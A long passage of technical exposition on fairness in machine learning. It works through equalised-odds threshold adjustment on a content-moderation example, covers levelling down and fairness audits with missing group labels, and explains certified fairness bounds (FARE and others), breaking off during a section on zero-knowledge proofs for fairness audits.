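The method is easiest to follow with yes-or-no flags. In the moderation example, the model caught 80 of group A's 100 violations and wrongly flagged 45 of its 900 innocent posts. Suppose its results for A stay the same but it now does worse on group B, catching 148 of 200 violations (74%) and wrongly flagging 112 of 800 innocent posts (14%).

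1. **Plot each group's rates.** Put the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical one. A is at (0.05, 0.80) and B at (0.14, 0.74). Equalised odds holds when the two points coincide.

2. **Draw the region each group can reach.** The platform can override some of the model's decisions at random. If it drops every flag, a group moves to (0, 0), and if it flags everything, the group moves to (1, 1). Reversing every decision moves A to (0.95, 0.20). By mixing these options the platform can reach any point in the parallelogram with these three points and A's original point as corners. It can't get outside the parallelogram if all it uses is the model's flag and the author's group.

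3. **Find where the regions overlap.** B's point lies inside A's parallelogram, and so does the rest of B's region. The platform can therefore move A to B's rates, but it can't move B to A's.

4. **Choose the cheapest point in the overlap.** There are four unknowns, two for each group: the probability of a final flag when the model flagged the post, and the probability when it didn't. Call them *f* and *u*. The rates are then

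FPR(A) = 0.05 *f*(A) + 0.95 *u*(A), TPR(A) = 0.80 *f*(A) + 0.20 *u*(A)

FPR(B) = 0.14 *f*(B) + 0.86 *u*(B), TPR(B) = 0.74 *f*(B) + 0.26 *u*(B)

The platform requires FPR(A) = FPR(B) and TPR(A) = TPR(B), and minimises the total loss from errors. Because the loss and the constraints are linear in the four unknowns, this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. At least one corner of the overlap always minimises the loss.

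Suppose a missed violation is twice as bad as a wrongful flag. Across both groups there are 1,700 innocent posts and 300 violating ones, so the loss is 1,700 × FPR + 600 × (1 − TPR). Flagging nothing gives a loss of 600, flagging everything gives 1,700, and B's own point gives 394, so B's point is the best choice. The platform leaves B's decisions alone and sets *f*(A) = 0.9 and *u*(A) = 0.1, which means it drops a random tenth of A's flags and flags a random tenth of the posts from A that the model had passed.

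Both groups now have a wrongful-flag rate of 14% and a catch rate of 74%. A's wrongful flags have risen from 45 to 126 and its caught violations have fallen from 80 to 74, while B's rates have not changed. If a missed violation were only as bad as a wrongful flag, the best way to satisfy equalised odds would be to flag nothing, which would produce 300 errors instead of 316.

B's region may overlap A's only partly. The best point is then often where their edges cross, and in that case both groups receive some random decisions.

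### From flags to scores

A score gives the platform more options, because it can move the threshold. For each group, every threshold produces a pair of true and false positive rates, and the line through these pairs is the group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. Equalised odds requires every group to be at the same point. If the curves cross at a useful point, the platform can give each group the threshold that produces it. However, the curves often meet only at the two ends, where the platform flags nothing or everything.

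Choosing thresholds at random also solves this. Suppose that in the better-predicted group a threshold of 0.8 gives a false positive rate of 4% and a true positive rate of 60%, while a threshold of 0.5 gives 20% and 80%. If the platform tosses a coin between the two thresholds for each post, the rates are 12% and 70%. It always flags posts scoring above 0.8, never flags those below 0.5, and flags those in between half the time. A group whose scores are less accurate might reach 12% and 70% with one fixed threshold. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) bases a newer method on the same fact, that choosing randomly between two thresholds lets a group reach any point on the straight line between the two matching points of its curve.

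The lowest curve limits what is achievable for every group, as it did for the lender. Equal opportunity is easier to satisfy because only one of the two rates has to match, so one fixed threshold per group is enough, without random decisions. For full equalised odds, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* notes that the best rule always uses randomised thresholds that differ by group.

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) found that adjusting the thresholds of the single most accurate model matched or beat every other method tested, on all six datasets. Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models to test a selection of the improvements that hundreds of papers had offered since 2016, and compared the methods at the same permitted gap in error rates. The 2016 paper had already proved that if a score is close to the best possible one, the adjusted decisions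 are close to the best that satisfy equalised odds.

Moritz Hardt co-wrote both papers, but the comparison looks thorough. Its main limitation for moderation is that it used only tables of personal characteristics, so the results may not carry over to models that read text. Researchers still use the random adjustment as a first step. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), for example, applies it and then changes the stakes of a decision, so that people's behaviour shifts and predictive parity can hold as well.

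### Objections to using the group

A company can build the adjustment from total counts for each group, but to apply it, the company has to know which group each person belongs to. A lender could ask, but a platform would usually have to guess, and a wrong guess would apply the wrong rule to that person. Even when the groups are known, two people with the same score can get different decisions because they belong to different groups, or by chance if they belong to the same one.

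Separate thresholds by race appear to be forbidden in US lending. The 2012 edition of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars creditors from considering race or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction" unless the law permits or requires it (GPO, 2012).

A lender might answer that a single threshold also discriminates through its effects, which US lawyers call disparate impact, but this answer has become much weaker. In its commentary on the regulation, the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, now interprets the Act as allowing neutral practices unless a lender intends them as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. The agency adopted this position in a rule finalised in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The rule also limits special lending programmes that target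 customers by race or sex, according to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*.

The law may change again. Two organisations sued over the rule in October 2026, according to a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). For now, the single threshold looks legally safer, although it gave reliable Black borrowers the worst deal in the FICO study. The CFPB's commentary leaves room for self-tests, so a lender can measure a racial gap even though it may not be allowed to use race to correct it. These rules apply only to credit, so they don't settle what a platform may do.

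The moral objection to random decisions is stronger for sanctions than for loans. In the worked example, about 86 innocent posts from A get a flag although the model had judged them harmless, and any of those flags would be hard to defend to an author who appealed. Scores reduce the problem because only the cases between two thresholds are then decided at random. Cruz and Hardt show that a small tolerance can make random decisions unnecessary. In one of their examples, it was enough to let the groups' rates differ by up to five percentage points.

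Hardt and colleagues defend treating groups differently because it shifts the burden of poor predictions from the group to the lender. With a single threshold, people in a group that the score predicts badly miss out on loans, and the lender has little reason to improve the predictions. Under equal opportunity, the lender loses profit instead, which it can recover by collecting better data. Equalised odds strengthens this incentive, because poor predictions for even a small group limit the results for everyone. Hardt and colleagues recommend the adjustment only when better features and more data are no longer an option.

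This defence works better for a lender than for a platform. A lender that makes more mistakes loses its own money, whereas a platform's mistakes mostly harm the authors it wrongly punishes and the readers it fails to protect. The platform has an incentive to improve its model only if those people can penalise it, for instance through appeals, fines or lost users.

### Two situations with the same statistics

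Equalised odds uses only three facts about each person: the true outcome, the prediction and the group. Hardt and colleagues call such tests oblivious and prove that they cannot distinguish between two imaginary situations that most people would judge differently.

In the first situation, 88% of one group repay and 12% of the other. Each person has a financial record that reflects whether they will repay, plus some noise, and is otherwise unrelated to group. The most accurate score adds points to the record for belonging to the group that repays more often, which looks like profiling. In the second situation, repayment depends only on wealth, and one group is wealthier. The most accurate score is wealth alone, with no adjustment for group.

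The paper chooses the distribution of wealth so that outcome, group and score have the same joint statistics in both situations. Both scores therefore violate equalised odds by the same amount, and any other test based on those three facts must also give the same result for both. The correction in each case is to subtract the points for group. This removes the profiling in the first situation, but in the second it gives equally wealthy people different scores according to their group. Seeing the features doesn't help to tell the situations apart unless someone also knows what the features mean and what causes what.

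For this reason the paper presents equalised odds as a way to find problems that deserve investigation, and doesn't treat passing or failing the test as proof that a model is fair or unfair. It also warns that the recorded outcome may be unreliable or biased. In the moderation example, suppose that 40 of B's 148 "caught violations" were harmless posts that annotators had misread. The adjusted model would still show a false positive rate of 14% for both groups, but the true rate for B would be about 18%, and the method can't correct this error.

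### Levelling down

The worked example reached equality entirely by making the results for A worse. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and argue that it is a common result of enforcing fairness criteria. They illustrate it with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its designers can first label more of the uncertain Black patients "high risk", which catches more cancers but leads to some unnecessary scans. At some point further changes would reduce accuracy too much, and a gap still remains. The designers can close it only by relabelling some white patients "low risk", which leaves more of their cancers undetected and doesn't help any Black patient.

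Ordinary methods take the second step because most of them look for the most accurate model that satisfies the criterion. Changing the decisions the model was least sure about reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of these. Moving both groups towards the middle therefore loses less accuracy than raising the worse-off group all the way. Mittelstadt and his co-authors ran the standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In the results they report, the disadvantaged group gained and the advantaged group lost. They accept that this alone doesn't show the losses were avoidable. Developers also tend to report only the gap between groups, which hides who gained and who lost.

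Philosophers have long debated whether equality of this kind has any value. A strict egalitarian, who thinks equality is good in itself, must say that abolishing public housing would be an improvement in one respect, since nobody would then have more of it than anyone else. Most egalitarians also care about how well off people are, so they have grounds to reject the abolition. Mittelstadt and colleagues think developers adopted the strict view by accident, because gaps are easy to measure. They accept fairness criteria as a warning sign but object to using them to choose a model.

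Their alternative is to set a minimum standard for every group, such as a minimum share of cancers caught, and to leave groups already above it alone. This suits cancer screening, where a missed case is far worse than an unnecessary scan, but in moderation both errors can be serious. The platform in the worked example could bring B's false positive rate down to A's 5% by dropping about 64% of B's flags at random, but it would then catch only 26% of B's violations instead of 74%. With scores, it could choose more sensibly which flags to drop. To match A on both rates, it would need a model that classifies B's posts more accurately.

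Levelling down also happens in live systems. After a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers adverts for opportunities to make their audiences more balanced. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change improved the agreed measure but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the adverts. The settlement's measures contained nothing to prevent this.

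### Auditing with incomplete group labels

All of this assumes that the auditor knows everyone's group. In practice the records often have gaps, because an organisation never asked or people declined to answer. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated audits under these conditions. The data came from US census surveys, and the four tasks were to predict a person's income, employment, public health insurance and whether they had moved home. Each audit compared ordinary training with four ways of making a model fairer:

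- Feature mixing blends training examples that have the same label but come from different states or years.
- Protected-group mixing does the same across racial or sex groups.
- Reweighing gives training examples different weights according to their group and label.
- Threshold optimisation is the equalised-odds adjustment, with thresholds fitted on a quarter of the data held back for the purpose.

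The table shows the average change from ordinary training, in percentage points. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates. The last column shows the change in the equalised-odds gap between groups defined by race and sex together, so a negative number means a smaller gap.

| Method | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature mixing | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
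| Reweighing | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Protected-group mixing | −1.0 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Threshold optimisation | −13.3 | −5.7 | −8.7 |

Only threshold optimisation narrowed the gap much, but it lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, both for the worst-off group and for the population as a whole. The worst-off group's balanced accuracy fell by 3.2 points, less than the population's. Tomar also tracked individual groups and found no clear sign, beyond the usual variation between runs, that the loss was concentrated in one of them. He concludes that the adjustment levelled down, and that nearly every group lost a similar amount.

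The 13.3 points overstate the loss of accuracy, because this method was set to maximise balanced accuracy while the others aimed at plain accuracy. The average also includes runs in which the method had few or no group labels. The results do not contradict Cruz and Hardt, who compared methods at equal gaps. The other three methods in Tomar's audits lost little accuracy largely because they left the gap almost unchanged.

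Tomar's main argument is that an audit's headline figures mean little without a baseline. When threshold optimisation narrowed the gap by race or by sex, it made things worse for some combination of the two in 94.2% of cases. Rerunning ordinary training with a different random seed did the same in 55.0% of comparable cases. Only 1.7% of the improvements from threshold optimisation kept accuracy within one point of the original model, the limit set by Tomar's selection rule. Among those, some combination of race and sex fared worse in 61.7% of cases, which is too close to the 55.0% baseline to distinguish from it.

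Hiding some or all of the labels changed which method the audit recommended in 37.3% of comparisons, less often than rerunning the whole audit with every label present, which changed the recommendation in 53.8%. When all the labels were hidden, the recommendation changed in 60.2% of comparisons. That figure is inflated, because without labels two of the methods produce exactly the same model as ordinary training, and the audit chose between the identical models by alphabetical order. Counting the identical models as one lowered the figure to 43.7%.

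These results don't show that an auditor can manage without group labels, because Tomar hid the labels only from the methods that adjust the model and used the full set to measure the gaps and choose a winner. An auditor with incomplete records would lack them for measurement too. The reruns also used different samples of people, so part of the 53.8% comes from the data rather than from chance in the method.

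Tomar proposes that every audit report disclose nine things:

- **What the audit compared:** all the candidate methods; the rule for choosing between them, including any accuracy limit and tie-breaker; and which candidates gave identical predictions.
- **What to compare the results with:** how much the same figures change when the audit is rerun with all labels present; what share of labels was available; and whether labels were missing at random or more often for some groups.
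- **Who bears the cost:** gaps for combinations such as race and sex together; accuracy for the worst-off group beside that for everyone; and which group is worst off, with how often that changes between runs.

Some jurisdictions already require part of this by law. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools to report results by sex, by race and by combinations of the two, and to count the people whose group is unknown. Tomar knows of no standard that requires the check for identical candidates, the rerun baseline or the identity of the worst-off group.

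He argues that the list takes little effort to follow because it needs no demographic data that an organisation doesn't already hold. That seems too optimistic about the rerun baseline, which requires a complete set of labels. An organisation with gaps in its records could compute the baseline only for people whose group it knows, who may not be typical if some groups decline to answer more often than others.

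## FARE: a certified upper limit on unfairness

A measured gap between two groups describes one model and one sample of people. It can be unstable, as Tomar's reruns showed, and it stops applying once someone trains a different model on the same data. A fairness certificate instead gives a proven upper limit on the gap. One kind covers every classifier that anyone could train on a given set of processed data and holds with a stated probability, such as 95%.

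Certificates of this kind come from fair representation learning, which divides the work between a data producer and data consumers. The producer runs its original records through an encoder, a program that turns each record into a simplified version with less information about the person's group. Consumers then train classifiers on the simplified records alone. The producer can't control the consumers, who might ignore fairness or even discriminate on purpose.

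Many earlier methods trained a second model to guess each person's group from the simplified record, and adjusted the encoder until the guesses failed. But a better model might still guess correctly. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies in which this kind of training made the processed data look fairer than they were. Its method, Fairness with Restricted Encoders, limits how well any model could guess the group.

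### Five requirements

Jovanović and colleagues set five requirements for a practical certificate:

1. It holds with high probability for the sample that the producer actually has. A limit that holds only on average over many possible samples could fail for this one.
2. It holds for a sample of limited size. Some earlier limits become exact only as the sample grows without end.
3. It assumes nothing about how the data are distributed. One earlier certificate is valid only if the data are a mixture of bell curves.
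4. It covers every type of classifier, because the producer doesn't choose the consumer's model.
5. Someone has computed it on real data and got a value below 1. The largest possible gap is 1, so a limit of 1 rules nothing out.

They found no earlier method for fair representations that met all five requirements. The probability in the first requirement comes from the random choice of sample, so at 95%, at most one certificate in twenty should be wrong. The 95% doesn't mean that the classifier treats 95% of people fairly.

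### Sorting people into cells

FARE's encoder is a decision tree, which splits people by one feature at a time until each person is in one of a finite number of cells. Everyone in a cell gets the same simplified record, made from the median or most common value of each feature, so a consumer can't tell them apart. In one tree built from US census data, a single cell held everyone over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science.

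An ordinary decision tree looks for splits that separate people by outcome, such as high earners from low earners. FARE's tree also avoids splits that separate the protected groups. It chooses the split that minimises

(1 − γ) × Gini(label) + γ × (0.5 − Gini(group))

averaged over the new cells according to their size. The Gini impurity of a cell is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of its members with a given label or from a given group. It is 0 when all the members are alike and 0.5 when they are evenly mixed. The formula therefore favours cells whose members share a label but come from both groups, and γ sets how much the mixing of groups counts.

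### Deriving the limit

Suppose a tree has sorted the posts of two groups of authors into three cells:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of group A's posts | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Share of group B's posts | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Someone who sees only the cell has to guess the author's group. Balanced accuracy here is the average of the shares of A and B guessed correctly, and a coin toss scores 0.5. The best strategy is to name the group with the larger share of its members in that cell: A for cell 1, B for cell 3 and either for cell 2. Naming A for cell 2 gets 80% of A and 30% of B right, so the best balanced accuracy is 0.55.

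Any classifier can act as a guesser if we read a flag as "A" and no flag as "B". Let *a* and *b* be the shares of A's and B's posts that it flags. It then guesses correctly for a share *a* of A and a share 1 − *b* of B, so

balanced accuracy = (*a* + 1 − *b*) / 2

which rearranges to

*a* − *b* = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

If the classifier flags B more often, we swap the two guesses and get *b* − *a* instead. Since no guesser can beat the best one, every classifier satisfies

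**|*a* − *b*| ≤ 2 × (best balanced accuracy) − 1**

The left-hand side is the demographic parity gap. In the example, the limit is 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.10. A classifier that flags everything in cell 1 and nothing else reaches this limit, because it flags 50% of A's posts and 40% of B's. No classifier whose only input is the cell can exceed it, even if its designer wants to discriminate.

Researchers knew this inequality before FARE but couldn't turn it into a practical certificate, because a neural network encoder has too many possible outputs for anyone to work out the best guesser. With a finite number of cells, they can find the best guesser by counting.

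### The sampling margin

The shares in the table come from a sample, so the true ones may differ. To allow for this, FARE looks at the mix of groups inside each cell. If A and B have equally many posts, cell 1 is 55.6% A, cell 2 is evenly split and cell 3 is 60% B. The cells hold 45%, 30% and 25% of all posts, and the average of the larger shares, weighted by cell size, is again 0.55. FARE then replaces each estimate with a cautious one:

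- It uses the training data to put a confidence interval around each group's share of the whole population.
- It uses a second sample, which played no part in building the tree, to put an interval around the mix in each cell, and takes the end that favours the guesser.
- It uses a third sample to estimate how many people fall into each cell, and adds a margin for the error in the weighted average.

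The three steps may fail with probabilities of 0.5%, 4% and 0.5%, so the chance that any of them fails is at most 5%.

The margin can be large. With 10,000 posts in each of the three samples, half from each group, this procedure raises the limit in the example from 0.10 to about 0.18. With a million posts in each, the limit is about 0.11. A tree with more cells needs more data, because each cell holds fewer people.

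### Extending the limit to equalised odds

A demographic parity certificate restricts good classifiers as well as bad ones. A perfect model for the earlier moderation example has a gap of 0.10, so a certificate below 0.10 would mean nobody could build that model from the processed data.

Conditioning on the true label avoids this. The producer repeats the calculation with innocent posts only, which gives an upper limit on the gap in false positive rates, and then with violating posts only, which gives an upper limit on the gap in true positive rates. Jovanović and colleagues average the two limits and allow each calculation a 2.5% chance of failure. For sanctions it's better to report the two limits separately, because an average of 0.05 could combine a limit of 0.10 for innocent people with a limit of zero for rule-breakers.

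The second calculation requires far more labelling when violations are rare. At the 0.2% prevalence that Meta reports for violent and graphic content, a platform would need to label about 15 million randomly chosen posts to fill three samples with 10,000 violations each.

### FARE's results

Jovanović and colleagues tested FARE on three datasets. Two came from 2014 US census data, one covering about 184,000 people in California and the other about 1.6 million across the country. For both, the task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the groups were men and women. The third, Health, had about 218,000 patients. The task was to predict a score for how many serious illnesses each patient had, and the groups were patients above and below 60.

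For one tree on the Health data, a small neural network trained on the cells was 79.3% accurate. Its measured gap was 26.2 percentage points, and the certified limit was 39.1. The researchers then trained 24 other classifiers on the same cells, half to be accurate and half to be as unfair as possible. All 24 had gaps below that limit. Some of those trained for accuracy had larger gaps than the original network, so an auditor who had tested only that network would have underestimated the risk.

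FARE could reduce the gap almost to zero, with some loss of accuracy. On the national census data, a tree with six cells brought the measured gap down to 0.5 points and was 75.1% accurate. Always guessing the more common income class would have been 68% accurate.

Another set of runs, for which the paper does not name the dataset, shows how the number of cells affects the certificate. The gaps and certificates are in percentage points:

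| Priority | Most cells allowed | Accuracy | Measured gap | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 3 | 73.5% | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Fairness | 50 | 77.7% | 0.4 | 8.2 |
| Balanced | 3 | 78.6% | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| Balanced | 50 | 80.5% | 4.9 | 19.1 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 78.6% | 8.1 | 13.8 |
| Accuracy | 50 | 81.2% | 5.8 | 30.3 |

In the last two rows, the measured gap fell from 8.1 to 5.8 points while the certificate more than doubled. Smaller cells widen the sampling margin. They also give a hostile consumer more ways to separate the groups, even if an ordinary classifier doesn't use them. This matters when other organisations will build the classifiers. A platform that trains and runs its own model would usually learn more from measuring that model's gap, with a confidence interval.

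The certificates were even looser when the researchers reused the Health data for five new prediction tasks. The most accurate classifiers with a measured gap of at most 5 points had certificates ranging from 12 to 57 points. As accuracy rose, the equalised-odds certificates loosened more sharply than the demographic parity ones.

FARE's best accuracy on the main tasks was at most 1.5 points below that of a classifier trained on the original data. It took about three seconds on the California data, while four alternatives that offered no certificate took 19 to 57 minutes. The paper reports accuracy only for the whole population, so its results don't show whether one group lost more accuracy than another, which leaves open the question of levelling down.

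### A limit on errors in a nearby population

*Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2022) certifies a finished model instead of a dataset. It puts an upper limit on the model's loss, such as its error rate, for any hypothetical population that has the same base rate in each group and lies within a chosen Hellinger distance of the training data. This distance is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations with nothing in common.

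Kang and colleagues require equal base rates, although real groups often differ, because demographic parity and equalised odds can then both hold without the conflicts that Kleinberg and his co-authors proved. In such a population, differences in base rates can't explain why a model does badly for one group.

The simpler version of the method divides people by group and true label, which gives four subpopulations for two groups and two labels. Only the sizes of the four may change. If *k* is a group's share of the imaginary population and *r* is a label's share, equal base rates mean that each subpopulation has size *k* × *r*. The certificate is the largest possible value of

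sum of *k* × *r* × (error rate in that subpopulation)

subject to

sum of √(*p* × *k* × *r*) ≥ 1 − ρ²

where *p* is the subpopulation's size in the training data and ρ is the permitted distance. The worst population contains as many as possible of the people for whom the model makes most mistakes. The calculation needs only the size and error rate of each subpopulation, so it works for any model, including one whose code is secret. A more general version also lets the people within each subpopulation change.

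No certificate can be issued if no population with equal base rates lies within the chosen distance. In the moderation example, the nearest such population has about 14.6% violations in both groups and is 0.05 away from the real data, so a platform that asked for a certificate at a distance of 0.04 would get none.

Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that a model trained on such data is probably unfair. That inference seems hasty, because whether a nearby population exists depends only on the data, so even a perfect model would not get a certificate.

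They tested the method on six datasets. On Adult, a census dataset, a small neural network predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, with men and women as the groups. The comparison was an imaginary model that made errors at the same rate, 14.8%, in all four subpopulations. The table gives the certified limits on the error rate:

| | Distance 0.1 | Distance 0.3 | Distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
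| Real model, only sizes change | 18.2% | 29.7% | 39.7% |
| Equal-error model, only sizes change | 14.8% | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| Real model, people may change too | 27.4% | 55.9% | 82.8% |
| Equal-error model, people may change too | 26.6% | 55.3% | 82.4% |

The certificate clearly separates the real model from the equal-error one when only the sizes change. If the people may change too, the two models get almost the same limits, so that version of the certificate mostly measures how badly any model could do on unfamiliar people.

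To put an upper limit on the gap between groups, an auditor needs a separate limit on the error rate for each combination of group and label, because a limit on overall error doesn't limit that gap. If each of these error rates is at most ε in a population, the demographic parity and equalised-odds gaps in that population are also at most ε. Kang and colleagues warn users not to read the certificate as a guarantee of fair treatment for each individual.

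### Training a model to have a low certificate

*PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that reduces a model's certified limit on unfairness. The classifier is a weighted vote among many simple rules, each comparing one feature with one threshold. The designer fixes the starting weights before seeing the data. For each group, the method calculates a range for the true rate of positive decisions. The range narrows with more data and widens as training moves the weights away from their starting values.

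The limit on the gap is the top of one group's range minus the bottom of the other's. If A's flag rate lies between 10% and 14% and B's between 12% and 17%, the gap can't exceed 7 points. Training minimises a weighted sum of this limit and a similar limit on the error rate. The same approach covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds.

Traditional bounds of this type apply to a classifier that picks a voter at random for each case, which can hide unfairness. Suppose one voter flags everyone in A and nobody in B, and another does the reverse. A random choice between them gives both groups a flag rate of 50%, yet every decision comes from a voter with a gap of 100 points. Bastian and colleagues therefore extended the bound to a fixed vote with no random choice. They obtained these averages over five runs:

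| Dataset and groups | Error rate: limit | Error rate: measured | Equalised-odds gap: limit | Equalised-odds gap: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 21.5% | 20.3% | 3.9 points | 0.8 points |
| COMPAS, race | 40.3% | 36.3% | 28.4 points | 14.0 points |
| German credit, age | 37.0% | 29.4% | 26.8 points | 5.2 points |
| MEPS (US medical survey), race | 21.5% | 15.1% | 36.8 points | 2.6 points |

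The limit for Adult is less impressive than it looks because the equalised-odds figure weights each class by its size, and only 24% of the people in Adult are high earners. For high earners alone, the limit was 11.0 points and the measured gap was 1.8. On a platform where very few posts break the rules, the same weighting would mean that missed violations barely affect the figure.

A model with a low limit can also be of little use. In the German data, 70% of applicants are good credit risks, so a lender who approved everyone would be wrong 30% of the time, compared with 29.4% for the certified model. On MEPS, the dataset with the most features, the limit was about fourteen times the measured gap. Bastian and colleagues think the final steps of their training method work less well with so many features.

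### Individual fairness by construction

Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, aim for a guarantee that covers every possible input instead of group averages. Their version of individual fairness requires a decision to stay the same when only the protected attribute changes. Checking this after training is hard. They cite an earlier study that found 19 of 25 classifiers unfair and could not determine whether the other six were fair.

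Zhang and Sun's method starts with a network that is already fair and keeps it fair while it learns. A network with all weights set to zero meets the definition because it gives everyone the same answer, but it can hardly learn. They therefore suggest starting with tiny random weights and using an existing verification program to confirm that the network is fair. The training steps use randomised response, a survey technique that protects sensitive answers by replacing some of them at random. Zhang and Sun prove that these steps preserve fairness, and report that the resulting models were accurate and took much less time to train than models from a method that runs a verifier during training.

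This guarantee rules out direct use of the protected attribute, but not the use of stand-ins for it. The bank that scores applicants only by postcode would pass. So would a moderation model that takes a post's text but not the author's race as input, even if it flagged one dialect far more often than another.

### When the population changes

FARE's certificate applies to the population the samples came from. Suppose group B's posts in the three-cell example shift from (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), while A's stay the same. The best guesser's balanced accuracy rises to 0.60 and the limit on the gap rises to 0.20, but the old certificate's limit is still 0.10 plus the sampling margin. In general, the limit can rise by as much as the share of A's posts that change cells plus the share of B's that do. The producer cannot know those shares in advance.

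When Jovanović and colleagues trained FARE on Californian data from 2015 and tested it on data from 2016, the results got somewhat worse. A producer can recompute the certificate from a new sample without rebuilding the tree. But the new figure describes the people in that sample, and what people post can change within days of a war or an election. Kang's method allows for change, but only towards populations with equal base rates, so it doesn't cover ordinary changes in what people post.

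A certificate also covers only the groups someone named. A limit for men and women doesn't limit the gap between Black women and white men. FARE can handle more groups by comparing each pair and dividing the 5% chance of error among the pairs. With eight groups there are 28 pairs, and each comparison uses data from fewer people.

Biased labels affect FARE's two certificates differently. The demographic parity limit uses only cells and groups, so wrong labels can't invalidate it, but it doesn't limit the gap between groups in how often innocent people are flagged. The equalised-odds limit does, but it relies on the recorded labels. If annotators marked harmless posts in one dialect as violations, the comparison of innocent posts leaves those posts out, and the certificate doesn't protect the people who wrote them.

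The guarantee also fails if a consumer can combine the cells with other information, such as names from the original records. An outsider has to trust that the producer used the right data and did the calculation honestly, a problem that cryptographic proofs are meant to solve.

### Applying certificates to text

The experiments by Jovanović, Kang, Bastian and their colleagues all used tables of features, such as age, education and criminal record, and none tested a text moderation model. FARE would be hard to apply to text because the classifier would receive only a post's cell, not its words. If a reclaimed slur and a hostile use of the same word were in the same cell, the classifier couldn't treat them differently.

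FARE's confidence calculation works for any encoder with a finite number of outputs, so a platform could group posts by meaning and certify the groups. Jovanović and colleagues tried ordinary clustering on the California data, using 2 to 500 clusters. The clustering did not use the protected attribute, and both the measured gaps and the certificates were much worse than with FARE's trees.

Kang and colleagues' method would be easier to apply because it needs only the model's errors on a sample of posts. A platform would still need to know each sampled post's correct label and its author's group.

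## OATH, FairProof and FairZK: proving fairness without showing the model

An auditor who wants to test a model before it sanctions anyone would ideally inspect both the model and its training data. Owners usually refuse, because the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) are a trade secret and the training data may include medical or financial records that the law protects. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) argues that companies will never use an audit method that exposes either. The owner could run the fairness test alone and report the result, but the auditor would then have to take the owner's word for it, as with FARE's certificates.

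A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A model's owner can use OATH, FairProof or FairZK to prove a statement about the model's fairness, but each proves a different one.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment fixes the model's weights before the test without revealing them. The owner combines the weights with a long random number and puts them through a hash function, which turns any input into a short string of characters. The owner then publishes the string. Nobody can work out the weights from the string. The owner can't find different weights that give the same string, so the auditor will notice if the model changes later.

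For the proof, suppose Ann has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. Ben is colour-blind and doubts that they differ. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ann then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers Ben is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

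A model reaches a decision through a long chain of additions, multiplications and comparisons. The owner commits to the numbers in the chain and proves that each result follows from the numbers before it. Producing the proof often takes orders of magnitude more computing than the calculation itself, so researchers try to prove as little as possible. They do any searching outside the proof and prove only that the answer is valid.

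### OATH: from a reference dataset to live decisions

An audit with OATH has three phases.

**Certification.** The owner can train the model by any method, as long as it outputs a score. The owner then sets a threshold for each group, much as in the credit-score adjustment, using a reference dataset of their choice that records each person's group and true label. After committing to the model, the thresholds and the data, the owner proves that the model's decision on every row is correct, while hidden counters add up the results for each group. For equalised odds, these are the four counts in a confusion matrix. Finally, the owner proves to the auditor that the gap between the groups is below a public limit, such as 5 percentage points, without revealing the counts.

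When a person requests a decision from the model, they sign the request and the model's owner signs the decision. The person's device then sends the auditor a hash of both. The auditor can't recover the request or decision from the hash, but can use it later to check the owner's records. If a record doesn't match, the signatures show who is at fault.

In the audit, the owner proves that the gap across all recorded decisions is below the limit. The auditor then picks the same number of records at random from each group, and the owner proves that these records match the hashes and that their decisions came from the committed model.

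A random sample is enough because a large error in the gap requires many false records. Suppose false records shift the demographic parity gap by ε. The shares of false records in the two groups must then add up to at least ε, so at least one group has a share of ε/2 or more. The chance that a sample of ν records from that group misses them all is at most

(1 − ε/2)^ν

With a sample of 3,800 records from each group, the chance of missing a shift of one percentage point is about five in a billion, and the chance of missing a shift of a quarter of a point is slightly less than 1%. The sample doesn't need to grow with the number of decisions.

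Franzese and colleagues apply the same formula to equalised odds, where it seems too optimistic. The true positive rate depends only on violating posts, so one false record among them shifts it more than it would shift a rate calculated over all posts. If a tenth of the posts are violations, the auditor would need about ten times as many records for the same assurance. The records also lack the true labels that equalised odds requires.

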